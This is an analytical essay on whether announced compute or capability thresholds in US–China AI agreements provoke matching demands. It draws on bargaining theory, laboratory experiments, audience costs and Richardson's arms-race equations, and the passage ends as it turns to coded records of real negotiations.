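# Do announced compute or capability thresholds in AI agreements provoke matching demands?

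## Thresholds, minimum demands and what counts as matching

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, and the governments of the United States and China discussed the risks of such systems in 2026. Such agreements usually need a threshold, which is a stated level of computing power or capability at which a permission, duty or claim begins or ends. Each party cares where the threshold falls for itself and for its rival, so it may publicly state the least it will accept, such as a quantity of computing power, a level of capability or equality with whoever leads. The question is whether others then demand at least as much, and what affects how likely they are to do so.

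In a hypothetical case, two states, A and B, negotiate over 100 units of permitted training compute, the computation that developers use to train AI models. A now has 70 units and B has 30. A announces that it needs at least 60.

B can read this as a concession, since A would give up 10 units and B could rise to 40. B can also read it as a claim to a permanent lead of 20 units and a hint that a serious AI power needs 60. B might accept the 40, or it might ask for 50, arguing that neither state should have more than the other. It might also answer that whatever makes 60 necessary for A makes 60 necessary for B. The two demands would then add up to 120, and no division of the 100 units would satisfy both.

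### What the units measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times 10²⁵. FLOP/s, by contrast, is the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that a treaty could set its threshold in either unit.

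The common unit of chip capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia processor. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

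The choice of unit affects what a party is asking for. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A cap on chips therefore limits how soon a state can train a large model, while a cap on FLOP limits the size of the training run, however many chips the state owns. If A counts operations and B counts chips, they could agree on a 60–40 split without agreeing on what is being split.

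Governments worry about what AI systems can do, and a capability threshold might address that worry more directly than a compute threshold. Developers and public bodies measure capability with evaluations, which test whether a model can, for instance, break into a computer network. But an evaluation needs a model to test, and Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that evaluations of known dangers do not cover unknown failure modes. Compute has practical advantages as a stand-in for capability. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), regulators can count it, detect it and deny it to others, and the supply chain for chips is concentrated. Regulators can also apply a compute threshold before a training run starts, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses. A developer has to set aside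 the chips for a large run well in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use.

The developer does not know how capable the result will be. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined earlier data on 46 language tasks to see whether scores rose predictably as larger training runs made models better at predicting text. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, they fell, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or showed too much noise or too little trend to support a forecast. Changing the text used to measure a model's progress could even reverse which training data looked better.

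Forecasts have improved since. The method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. However, it relies partly on scores researchers have already observed during training, so it helps a developer halfway through a run much more than a negotiator who wants to know what 60 units will yield before anyone has used them.

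Compute is also a loose proxy for capability in other ways. Models with similar FLOP totals can differ widely in ability because of post-training, the further training that follows the main run, according to the review of earlier work in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Training totals also omit inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime attaches a duty to inference compute.

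Training methods also improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, B could do with 30 units next year what takes 90 units today. It would also expose an ambiguity in A's demand. If A needs 60 units to reach a fixed level of capability, it will need only 20 a year from now. If A needs 60 to stay ahead of B, its requirement will not fall, because B's methods improve as well. B has more reason to contest the second kind of demand, but it cannot tell from the number alone which kind A is making.

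### Ceilings, triggers, ratios and minimums

A ceiling is a threshold that no party may exceed. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. They write that they chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities.

A trigger starts a duty, such as reporting or testing, and forbids nothing by itself. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. Triggers can also rest on capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which certain capabilities call for stronger security.

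A ratio ties one party's amount to another's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US export rule, requires a company that wants to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China to certify that total shipments of that product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers. The United States imposed this rule unilaterally rather than through an agreement, but it shows how a ratio works. If shipments to US customers double, the limit on shipments to China and Macau doubles too, without anyone making a new demand.

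An announced minimum, such as A's 60 units, is the least that a party publicly says it must be allowed to have, or must receive, before it agrees. Real AI examples with numbers are hard to find. The nearest American statement came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 20 November 2026. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that US laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He wanted the US to stay ahead, but did not present this as a condition for signing anything. China's Commerce Ministry had said in September that it would hold AI talks "on the principles of equality and mutual benefit", according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). "Equality" here may mean only equal standing in the talks.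 If both statements referred to computing power, they would contradict each other, since one side cannot lead while the two are equal.

The word "threshold" also doesn't specify whose conduct a number covers. If A says it needs at least 60, it is making a claim for itself that B can copy. If A says B may have no more than 30, B may reject that limit or retaliate against it. If B wants to match, its natural move is to insist that A accept 30 as well, which would push the total down.

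A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, among others, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the capacity of roughly 760 H100s (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The next day, China's Commerce Ministry objected to the measures and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The ministry was clearly responding to the US rule, but it did not claim an equal quantity of compute or propose an equal limit on American firms. Its response should therefore be classed as retaliation, because counting it as matching would inflate the evidence for matching demands.

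### Telling a matching demand from a coincidence

A matching demand is a claim to the same or an equivalent entitlement, made because another party claimed or received it. If A demands 60 units, B makes an equivalent claim by asking for enough chips to do what A could do with them. A request for the 40 units that A's demand leaves over is not equivalent. A request for 50 is a claim to parity, and it counts as matching only if A's announcement led B to make it.

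An upward ratchet is a sequence in which each side raises its claim in response to the other's and neither later lowers it. Suppose A claims 60 units and B responds by claiming 60 too. A wanted a lead of 20, so it raises its claim to 80, and B does the same. The demands now total 160 for the same 100 units. A single match is not yet a ratchet, and high opening bids that both sides later cut are ordinary haggling.

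B's demand counts as matching only if B made it because of A's, and that is hard to establish. Even if B announces a need for 60 units a month after A's announcement, both states may simply be reacting to the same technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for the largest systems has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At that pace, an honest estimate of what a competitive developer needs would quadruple in a year. Two governments that ignored each other would still raise their demands more or less in step.

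B may also have settled on 60 long before A spoke. Similarly, Bessent had been pushing for a step like the November chip rule for months before Washington released it, as the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported. The release came just before he left for talks with Chinese officials, so the date makes the rule look like a move in those talks. The approaching summit may well have influenced the timing, but it cannot explain why he wanted such a rule in the first place.

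Matching thresholds may also result from copying. An official who needs a number often borrows one already in use, without seeking an advantage over whoever set it. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that figure later became something of a standard in discussions of frontier regulation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four set compute thresholds, and two of those would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, although the two groups were not bargaining with each other. Two parties can easily choose the same power of ten by chance. Chance would be a much poorer explanation if A had demanded 61.5 units and B had then demanded the same.

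A higher threshold also does not always mean a greater demand. MLex reported that France and Germany pressed the European Commission to raise the AI Act's threshold to ease burdens on local firms. Raising the threshold relieves developers of a duty, so a government may want to do it to help domestic industry, regardless of what foreign governments are claiming.

Suppose B's published position in March is 35 units, A announces a minimum of 60 in April, and B demands 60 in May, citing A's figure as the reason. This would be convincing evidence of matching. The order of events is necessary but shows little on its own. B's explicit reference to A makes it less likely that the two were reacting separately to the same thing, though governments do cite rivals to justify what they already wanted. B's move away from 35 is the strongest evidence, because it counts against the idea that B had planned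 to demand 60 all along.

Even then, a technical breakthrough in April could have changed B's mind. A third state, C, that faced the same technology but took no part in the talks would offer a useful comparison. If C's stated needs jumped by a similar proportion that spring, technology would be the better explanation. The test can also miss real matching, because B might raise its demand in response to A without saying so, and an outsider with no record of B's earlier position could not tell.

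No AI treaty can yet be used to test this. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 has no verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as confidence-building rather than arms control. In November the two presidents reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but it appeared in no written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from bargaining theory and experiments, from older negotiations over warships, missiles and uranium enrichment, and from what governments and companies have so far said and done about chips and AI limits.

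## How another party may answer an announced minimum

Once A has announced that it needs at least 60 of the 100 units, B can reply in four ways. It can concede and take the remaining 40. It can match A by demanding 60, or exceed A by demanding, say, 65. It can also ignore the announcement and keep negotiating. B's best reply depends largely on whether it expects A to accept less than 60.

### The demand game

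Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) analyses bargaining with a game in which two players name their demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the amount available, each player gets what it asked for. If they don't, there is no agreement and both get the disagreement outcome, which for A and B would be continued racing.

Any two demands that exactly use up the total are an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its demand alone. Splits of 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 all qualify. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) points out that the game also has an equilibrium in which both players demand everything and get nothing from the bargain. By announcing a minimum, A tries to settle which equilibrium the two sides end up in. If B is sure that A will hold out for 60, asking for 40 is the best B can do.

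B will rarely be sure. Suppose that failed talks are worth 20 units to B. It has 30 units now, but racing is expensive and dangerous, so B considers it no better than an agreement that would allow it 20. If B concedes, it gets 40. If it matches, it gets 60 when A backs down and 20 when the talks fail. With p as the probability that A backs down, matching gives B an average of

60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p.

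This is more than 40 only if p is above one half, because B risks 20 units to gain 20.

The result depends on what B gets if the talks fail. If racing is worth 30 units to B, failed talks leave it only 10 worse off than conceding, and matching is the better choice once p is above one third. If racing is worth nothing to B, p has to be above two thirds. A state that is confident of its position in a race therefore has more reason to match than one that fears the race or doubts its supply of chips. The calculation assumes that B cares only about its own units. If B regards A's lead as a harm in itself, conceding is worth less than 40, though racing from behind may then be worth less than 20 as well.

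### How an announcement can bind the party that makes it

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why a party might deliberately arrange to be penalized for conceding. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will go no higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, he can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

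Governments can also make it hard for themselves to concede. Schelling observed that national representatives often seem to make public statements before talks to stir up opinion that will allow no concessions. A law can have the same effect if the other side can see that the legislature will not meet in time to change it. He also noted that a democratic government may be able to bind itself in ways that a totalitarian one cannot.

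Suppose that failed talks are worth 30 units to A, more than they are worth to B, because A leads. If B demands 60 and A accepts, A keeps 40 but loses something by going back on its word. A will accept only if that loss is below 10 units. To estimate p, B therefore has to estimate how much a retreat would hurt A.

The table shows B's average result when B thinks that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 units, and when B thinks the range is 0 to 40. The cost is the same however far A retreats, and B cannot withdraw its own demand.

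| B's demand | Chance A accepts (cost 0–20) | B's average (cost 0–20) | Chance A accepts (cost 0–40) | B's average (cost 0–40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (concede) | certain | 40 | certain | 40 |
| 50 (parity) | certain | 50 | 50% | 35 |
| 60 (match) | 50% | 40 | 25% | 30 |
| 65 (exceed) | 25% | 31 | 13% | 26 |

If A would lose at most 20 units by retreating, B does best by asking for parity. A would keep 50 units, and the loss from retreating would not be large enough to make racing more attractive. If A might lose as many as 40 units, B does best by conceding. Exceeding A's minimum is the worst reply in both cases, and if B demanded more than 70 units, A would rather race even if it lost nothing by retreating. B might still open with a demand for 65 if it expected to be able to lower its demand later.

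This is why B's own loss from retreating matters. Suppose B demands 60 and, if A stands firm, can fall back to 40 with a loss of 5 units. B then gets 35 at worst, and gains on average from matching if the probability p that A backs down is above one fifth. With a loss of 10 units, p must be above one third. With a loss of 20 units or more, B does no better by retreating than by letting the talks fail, so the threshold returns to one half. B therefore risks little by making a matching demand that it can easily drop. But if A knows that B can easily drop the demand, A has little reason to give way, and p falls.

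A round or principled figure is also easier to defend than an arbitrary one. Schelling doubted that a union could commit firmly to a wage of $2.07½ as a bare number, although it could commit to a principle, such as profit sharing, that happened to produce that number. B would have trouble explaining why it needs exactly 57 units, but it can defend 50 by appealing to equality and 60 by citing A's own announcement.

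Ignoring A's announcement works best if B is known to be out of reach before A makes it. Schelling argued that such a party has an advantage, because the other side cannot deter it by committing first. Once A has bound itself and B has heard about it, disbelief no longer helps. B may still want to stay silent to help A retreat, because A has less to take back if B never treats the 60 as final. A side that wants a concession can also offer its opponent a reinterpretation of the original position, so that giving way doesn't look like surrender. Or the two sides can change the subject of the bargain until nobody can compare the result with the opening demand.

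### Why both sides make demands that cannot be met

If each side could see exactly how much the other would lose by backing down, they could avoid the worst clashes. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter and are each bound once they sign. One may sign before the other's signed letter arrives, and the sale then fails even though both wanted it.

Vincent Crawford formalized this idea in 1982. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyzes a close variant in which two players announce their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. The loss is either zero or more than the whole amount at stake, and each player learns only its own. An aggressive demand is tempting because a player may be unable to retreat while its opponent can. If each player has a probability q of being unable to retreat, the probability of deadlock is q², or 9% when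 q = 0.3.

Dutta proves that if q is above zero but below one half, every equilibrium of this game carries some risk of disagreement. The risk remains even though players are usually free to retreat, because a player who expects a flexible opponent has good reason to try a high demand, and the opponent reasons in the same way.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008. In their model, as Dutta describes it, the probability that a commitment holds is fixed in advance and does not depend on how much a player demands, so both players demand everything. Dutta objects that a bigger demand leaves the opponent less to gain by giving in, which makes the opponent more likely to hold out. When he allowed intermediate costs of backing down, and gave both players the same uncertain cost, which each observed with a small error, there was no disagreement in equilibrium.

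The two models differ on whether a party's firmness depends on how much the other side demands. If A's legislature has outlawed any figure below 60, A will reject a demand for 50 as firmly as one for 65, and the 2008 model fits better. If A's leaders are weighing embarrassment against a useful agreement, they will accept a demand for 50 more readily than one for 65, as in the table above.

Abreu and Gul (2000) add time to the analysis in *Bargaining and Reputation*. One player announces a demand, and the other either accepts at once or makes an incompatible demand. Each player has some chance of being a stubborn type that never gives in, and an ordinary player can pretend to be one. If the demands are incompatible, each player waits for the other to give in. Delay leaves both worse off, and the longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems that the player really is stubborn.

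A larger demand weakens the player who makes it. It offers the opponent so little for giving in that the opponent loses little by waiting, and the player takes longer to build a reputation for stubbornness. Suppose that A and B are equally impatient, that each sees a 5% chance that the other is stubborn, and that permanent deadlock is worth nothing to either. If B answers A's demand of 60 with its own demand of 60, neither gives way immediately. Abreu and Gul's formulas then give an ordinary B an average of 40 after counting the cost of delay, the same as it would have got by conceding. If B demands 65, its average is still 40, and it gives way at once 31% of the time. If B demands 50, A gives way at once 45% of the time, and B's average rises to about 44.5.

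The prediction depends on how common stubborn parties are and whether they choose their demands. In Abreu and Gul's model, stubborn parties have fixed demands, and delay disappears as such parties become very rare. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, lets them choose their demands, as Theresa May chose her public "red lines" for leaving the European Union. Almost any average result is then possible when stubborn parties are rare. When they are common, the two sides either agree at once or face such long delays that both end up with very little. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, consider commitments that wear off with time. The sides begin with incompatible offers and settle when one commitment lapses, on more equal terms if commitments lapse quickly.

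In these models, B has a reason to push back against A's figure if it thinks A can move, but B will often do better by claiming less than 60. The models most easily explain a matching demand when B can withdraw it with little penalty, or when B believes A's announcement was largely for show.

### Punishment at home

Much of the penalty a government faces for backing down comes from its own public, legislature or party. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Once a crisis has begun in this model, visible military strength has no direct effect on which side backs down. The side with the stronger domestic audience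 is less likely to do so.

If Fearon is right, B should look at A's domestic politics at least as closely as at its data centres. B should also be careful about matching in public. If B demands 60 in a closed meeting, it can drop the demand the next day, but the same demand in a televised speech starts to build up audience costs for B too. Schelling thought two sides that both feared this might agree to keep their talks secret.

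Fearon expected democracies to face higher audience costs, which would make an American minimum more binding than a Chinese one, but this is disputed. An autocrat's threat can be credible too, if elites can coordinate to punish him for retreating and foreign governments can see that risk. Researchers have also struggled to find clear cases since 1945 of a public holding a leader to a threat in a crisis, partly because leaders avoid threats that leave no way out and partly because the public tends to care more about the policy than about whether the leader kept his word. Few voters would notice if A went from 60 units of compute to 55, though legislators and AI companies might.

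Audience costs do not rule out retreat, either. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* models countries that look beyond the current dispute, so a leader may accept a large audience cost today if the resulting peace seems likely to last. A might likewise accept the embarrassment of a smaller share for a durable agreement, but not for one it expects to collapse within a year.

### Matching without a bet on retreat

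B may also raise its demand for reasons that have little to do with whether A will back down.

B may demand the same minimum because of what it learns from A's announcement. If A has more experience with large training runs and says it needs at least 60 units of compute, B may conclude that 60 units make something valuable possible. B should discount the claim, since A has a motive to exaggerate. But if B does believe it, B will want 60 units however much A gets, and an offer to cut both sides to 40 will not satisfy it.

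Anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just heard, may also affect B's answer. In three experiments published in 2001, Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found that whichever side made the first offer in a sale, buyer or seller, got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on its own target or on the least the first side might accept. Such an anchor works against matching, because it draws B towards terms that favour A. It could encourage matching only if B took 60 as a guide to its own needs rather than to the likely settlement.

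Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations matter in bottom-line setting*, studied the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. They found that the offers responders expected causally affected the lowest offer they would accept, and attributed this to bounded rationality, meaning that people reason with limited information and attention. This is evidence that a minimum can change, but the experiment did not test whether hearing a rival's minimum raises one's own.

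B may also object to inequality itself. In ultimatum games, responders often reject small offers even though they lose money by refusing. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, offers of 20% or less are very likely to be rejected, while proposers typically offer 40 to 50%. A's offer of 40 units is within that range. However, some theories of reciprocity they discuss predict that people become spiteful when someone's choice rules out an equal outcome, as a firm demand for 60 does. A government that reacts this way might refuse 40 units and race instead, even though racing is worth only 20 to it. Unlike a B that has learned something from the number 60, it would be content if both sides accepted 40.

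### What happened in bargaining experiments

In an early laboratory study, published in 1960, Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker paired students as buyers and sellers who exchanged written offers. Students with higher profit targets tended to earn more. Their partners' response was closer to conceding than to matching, but the targets were private and nobody announced a minimum.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested announced minimums directly. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, who played 16 rounds, each time dividing €12 with a new partner. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, responders set their minimum in secret. In another, they announced it before the offer and could not go below it. In a third, both players announced binding minimums at the same time.

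A purely self-interested responder who can bind herself should announce €10, because the proposer would still do no worse by agreeing than by refusing. Almost no responders did this. Across the two versions with announcements, their minimums averaged about €6.45, slightly more than half. By the last round of the version in which only responders could announce, their minimums were about €2.70 higher than the secret ones, and they earned about €2.30 more. The chance of agreement was also 21 percentage points higher than in the game with secret minimums. Proposers mostly gave responders what they asked for, and some learned to concede even to responders who demanded more than half.

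That is the clearest laboratory evidence of concession, but the experiment's design favoured concession. Proposers who faced an announced minimum could meet it or let the round fail, and could not answer with a binding minimum of their own. When both players announced at once, almost all of them eventually chose €5 or €6, and their combined demands fitted within the €12. These similar demands were not matching responses, because neither player had seen the other's figure before choosing.

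*Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) reports an experiment that comes closer to B's situation. Responders chose a minimum and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% set the penalty high enough to make accepting less pointless, even though proposers gave in more often and offered more to responders who did. In one variant, before responders chose, they learned the smallest share their proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this information did not change the responders' commitments. If people automatically answered one minimum with another, the effect should have appeared in this variant.

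Announcing a minimum does not always affect the chance of agreement as theory predicts. In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a model in which two parties negotiate over a shared good without knowing each other's costs. The model predicts that a commitment by only one party makes agreement less likely. Once they allowed for behaviour that did not aim at the highest payoff, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

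These results should apply only partly to governments. Strong evidence shows that people treat an equal split as an obvious place to settle, which gives some reason to expect the same of officials. But the students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment divided a windfall that neither player had a prior claim to, whereas A already has 70 units and may see a fall to 60 as a sacrifice. B may see the same 60 as an attempt to make an unfair lead permanent. The computer also enforced the students' minimums, so nobody had to guess whether an announcement was serious.

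In the versions with announcements, the students reached agreement more often over the 16 rounds as they learned what others would accept. Two governments negotiating a first limit on AI have no earlier rounds to learn from and much more to lose than €12. They also know each other and will meet again, so either might refuse a good offer to avoid looking weak in the next negotiation, a reason the students did not have.

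Schelling's historical examples are also open to dispute. *Reason Divorced from Reality*, a 2006 critique of his work, argues that he misdescribed the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam because he relied on microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook. The arithmetic of the one-half rule is sound if B knows how much it values racing and can estimate what A would lose by retreating. A real government may know neither, and its ministries may disagree about both.

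## When repeated matching pushes demands upward

A matching demand can end an exchange or lead to further demands. If A wants 60 units for its own reasons, B's demand for 60 gives A no reason to ask for more. Demands keep rising only if A's figure depends on B's, as it does when A wants to keep a lead. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races offers a way to calculate how far they rise, based on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

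### Richardson's equations, applied to demands

Richardson began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his model, a country adds arms faster when its rival has more of them and more slowly when its own arms are already a burden. If x and y are the arms of the two countries, the rate at which the first country adds arms is

dx/dt = ay − bx + g.

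Here a is how strongly the country reacts to its rival, b is how much expense and fatigue slow its buildup, and g is a fixed grievance. The second country has an equation of the same form. If both countries have the same coefficients, their arms settle at a steady level when b is larger than a, and normally grow without limit when a is larger.

As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out, Richardson never fixed what x and y had to be. Later researchers have used military budgets, warships, warheads and even degrees of hostility. They can equally stand for demands. Suppose that A and B each ask for a base of 20 units plus k times the other's last demand. The base is what a party would request if its rival asked for nothing, and k, the response strength, is how much its demand rises when the other's rises by one unit. (In Richardson's terms, k is a divided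 by b.) If both demands settle at the same level D, then D = 20 + kD, which gives

D = 20/(1 − k).

The table shows what each party asks for if both start at 20 and reply to each other once a round.

| k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 32 | 39 | 44 | 46 | 50 | 50 |
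| 0.8 | 20 | 36 | 49 | 59 | 67 | 89 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.2 | 20 | 44 | 73 | 107 | 149 | 519 | none |

With k at 0.5, each increase is half the size of the one before, and the two demands add up to 80 units. At 0.6, they add up to exactly 100 units, the joint limit. Between 0.6 and 1, the demands still settle, but their total exceeds the limit. At 0.8, each demand approaches 100 units. A and B could both get this much by raising the limit to 200 units, but the agreement would then permit twice the compute they have now. At 1 or above, the demands never settle.

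When k is below 1, the opening demand does not affect where the two sides finish. If k is 0.5 and A opens with 60, B asks for 50, A comes down to 45, B comes down to 42.5, and both end at 40 as before. An announced minimum therefore has a lasting effect in this model only if it changes the base or k, or if A refuses to come down.

The two sides may also react with different strengths. Demands settle whenever the product of the two response strengths is below 1, so one government can overreact without demands rising endlessly if the other reacts weakly enough. For example, if B adds 1.2 units for each unit that A adds, but A adds only 0.2 in return, B ends at about 58 and A at about 32, which together fit within the total.

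Adding a third party makes demands more likely to keep rising. If A, B and C each add k times the sum of the other two demands, the demands settle only when k is below one half. With a response strength of 0.6, demands would settle between two parties but rise without end among three. Smith notes that, in general, three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. Governments do sometimes react to the sum of other countries' forces, as when Britain aimed before the First World War for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

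Richardson tested his equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. As *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* recounts, he plotted the yearly increase against the total and found that his four points lay close to a straight line. At a total of about £227 million, the budgets were growing by £24 million a year, and at £264 million by £50 million. In his model, this acceleration means that reaction outweighed fatigue. But four points for a combined total cannot show who was reacting to whom. Smith observes that a country's spending would accelerate in the same way if its own arms industry kept pushing it up, even if the country ignored its rival. Later work on military spending found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better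 than most from 1962 to 1997, until the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. It always settles, because the reaction fades as the gap closes. He thought such rivalry had some effect but could not be the whole explanation, since arms races do occur. Under AI limits, B likewise has no reason to keep reacting once it is level with A if parity is all it wants, but if it fears what A could do with 60 units, it may keep reacting even when it has 60 itself.

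### Why demands may rise and not fall

The equations can lower demands as well as raise them. If k is 0.5 and both sides open at 80, their next demands are 60, 50 and 45. An upward ratchet therefore needs something that stops demands from falling. Suppose A opens at 60 and never lowers its demand. B asks for 50. A's formula now gives 45, but A stays at 60, and the demands add up to 110. If A could have lowered its demand, both sides would have finished at 40. A's refusal to do so blocks the agreement, even though the response to each demand is mild.

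Audience costs are one source of such refusals, because critics at home measure any retreat from the latest, higher public claim. Brandt, Colaresi and Freeman (2008), in *The Dynamics of Reciprocity, Accountability, and Credibility*, compared four statistical models of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The best-fitting model allowed Jewish public opinion about the prospects for peace to influence Israeli, Palestinian and American behaviour within the same month. Domestic opinion therefore seems to affect how rivals respond to each other, but this result does not show that it pushes them only towards harder positions.

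Investment can have a similar effect. If B builds data centres with 60 units of capacity during the talks, a limit of 40 would leave a third of that capacity idle. The companies that own the data centres, and their lenders, would have reason to lobby against the limit. A limit of 40 that B might have accepted before construction began could be unacceptable two years later.

A ceiling may also become a target. If an agreement allows each side 50 units and B has only 30, B's planners may think they are supposed to build the other 20. When the agreement comes up for renewal, B will then defend 50 as what it already has. Even the prospect of a limit can set off a rush. In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did the same. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the moratorium began seven months and "many hurried tests" later.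 The parties matched each other's restraint only after using the remaining time to test. A thesis, *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899–1987*, concludes that military inferiority led the Soviet Union to negotiate while it built up its strength, and that agreements required parity. Its data were sparse, and Soviet secrecy makes motives hard to establish, but a state in B's position could do the same with chips.

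### What slows or stops the climb

In Richardson's own model, cost limits escalation. Doubling the drag b halves both the base and k. A k of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and demands that would have risen forever settle at 25 each. But cost restrains demands less than it restrains weapons, because a government can ask for 80 units without buying any chips and bears the expense only if it has to build what it has claimed.

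Fear of ending up without an agreement can restrain demands sooner. Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". A government that does stop to think will notice when the combined demands pass 100, and will weigh another 10 units against a greater chance that the talks fail. In the earlier bargaining example, that comparison led B to ask for 40 or 50 when it could have demanded 60. A realistic k would therefore shrink as the combined demands approach 100, at least for a party that would do badly in a race. It might not shrink at all for a party that expects to win.

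A can also offer B something else in return for accepting less. If B would trade 10 units of compute for better access to A's markets, it can accept 40 while still believing it deserves 50. Such trades are most useful when a party gains nothing from restraint alone. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, review theoretical work on arms races in which governments prefer mutual arming to mutual restraint. Matching each other's moves on arms cannot produce cooperation in these races, because no government gains from cooperating, but linking arms to another issue can.

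Private talks keep audience costs down. *Stages, Turning Points, and Crises* (Druckman 2017, a reprint of a 1986 article) describes how they had some success in the negotiations over American military bases in Spain. After the ninth round deadlocked in September 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger met his Spanish counterpart, and the two produced a framework agreement. In the next round the Spanish delegation refused to treat that framework as authentic, and talks broke down again. Talks resumed after General Franco's death, and Spain got terms that may have been worse than it could have had earlier.

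Even when talks are private, negotiators may worry about looking weak to each other. *The Role of Process in Arms Control Negotiations*, which examines the test-ban talks and the first strategic arms talks, argues that direct communication makes negotiators more concerned about their status and their reputation as bargainers, and so less willing to concede.

### What researchers found when they coded real talks

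Political scientists have tested whether negotiators react this way by turning records of talks into numbers. Some score each side's concessions. Others sort negotiators' statements into hard ones, such as threats, and soft ones, such as promises. Both groups then check whether one side's score in one round predicts the other's next move.

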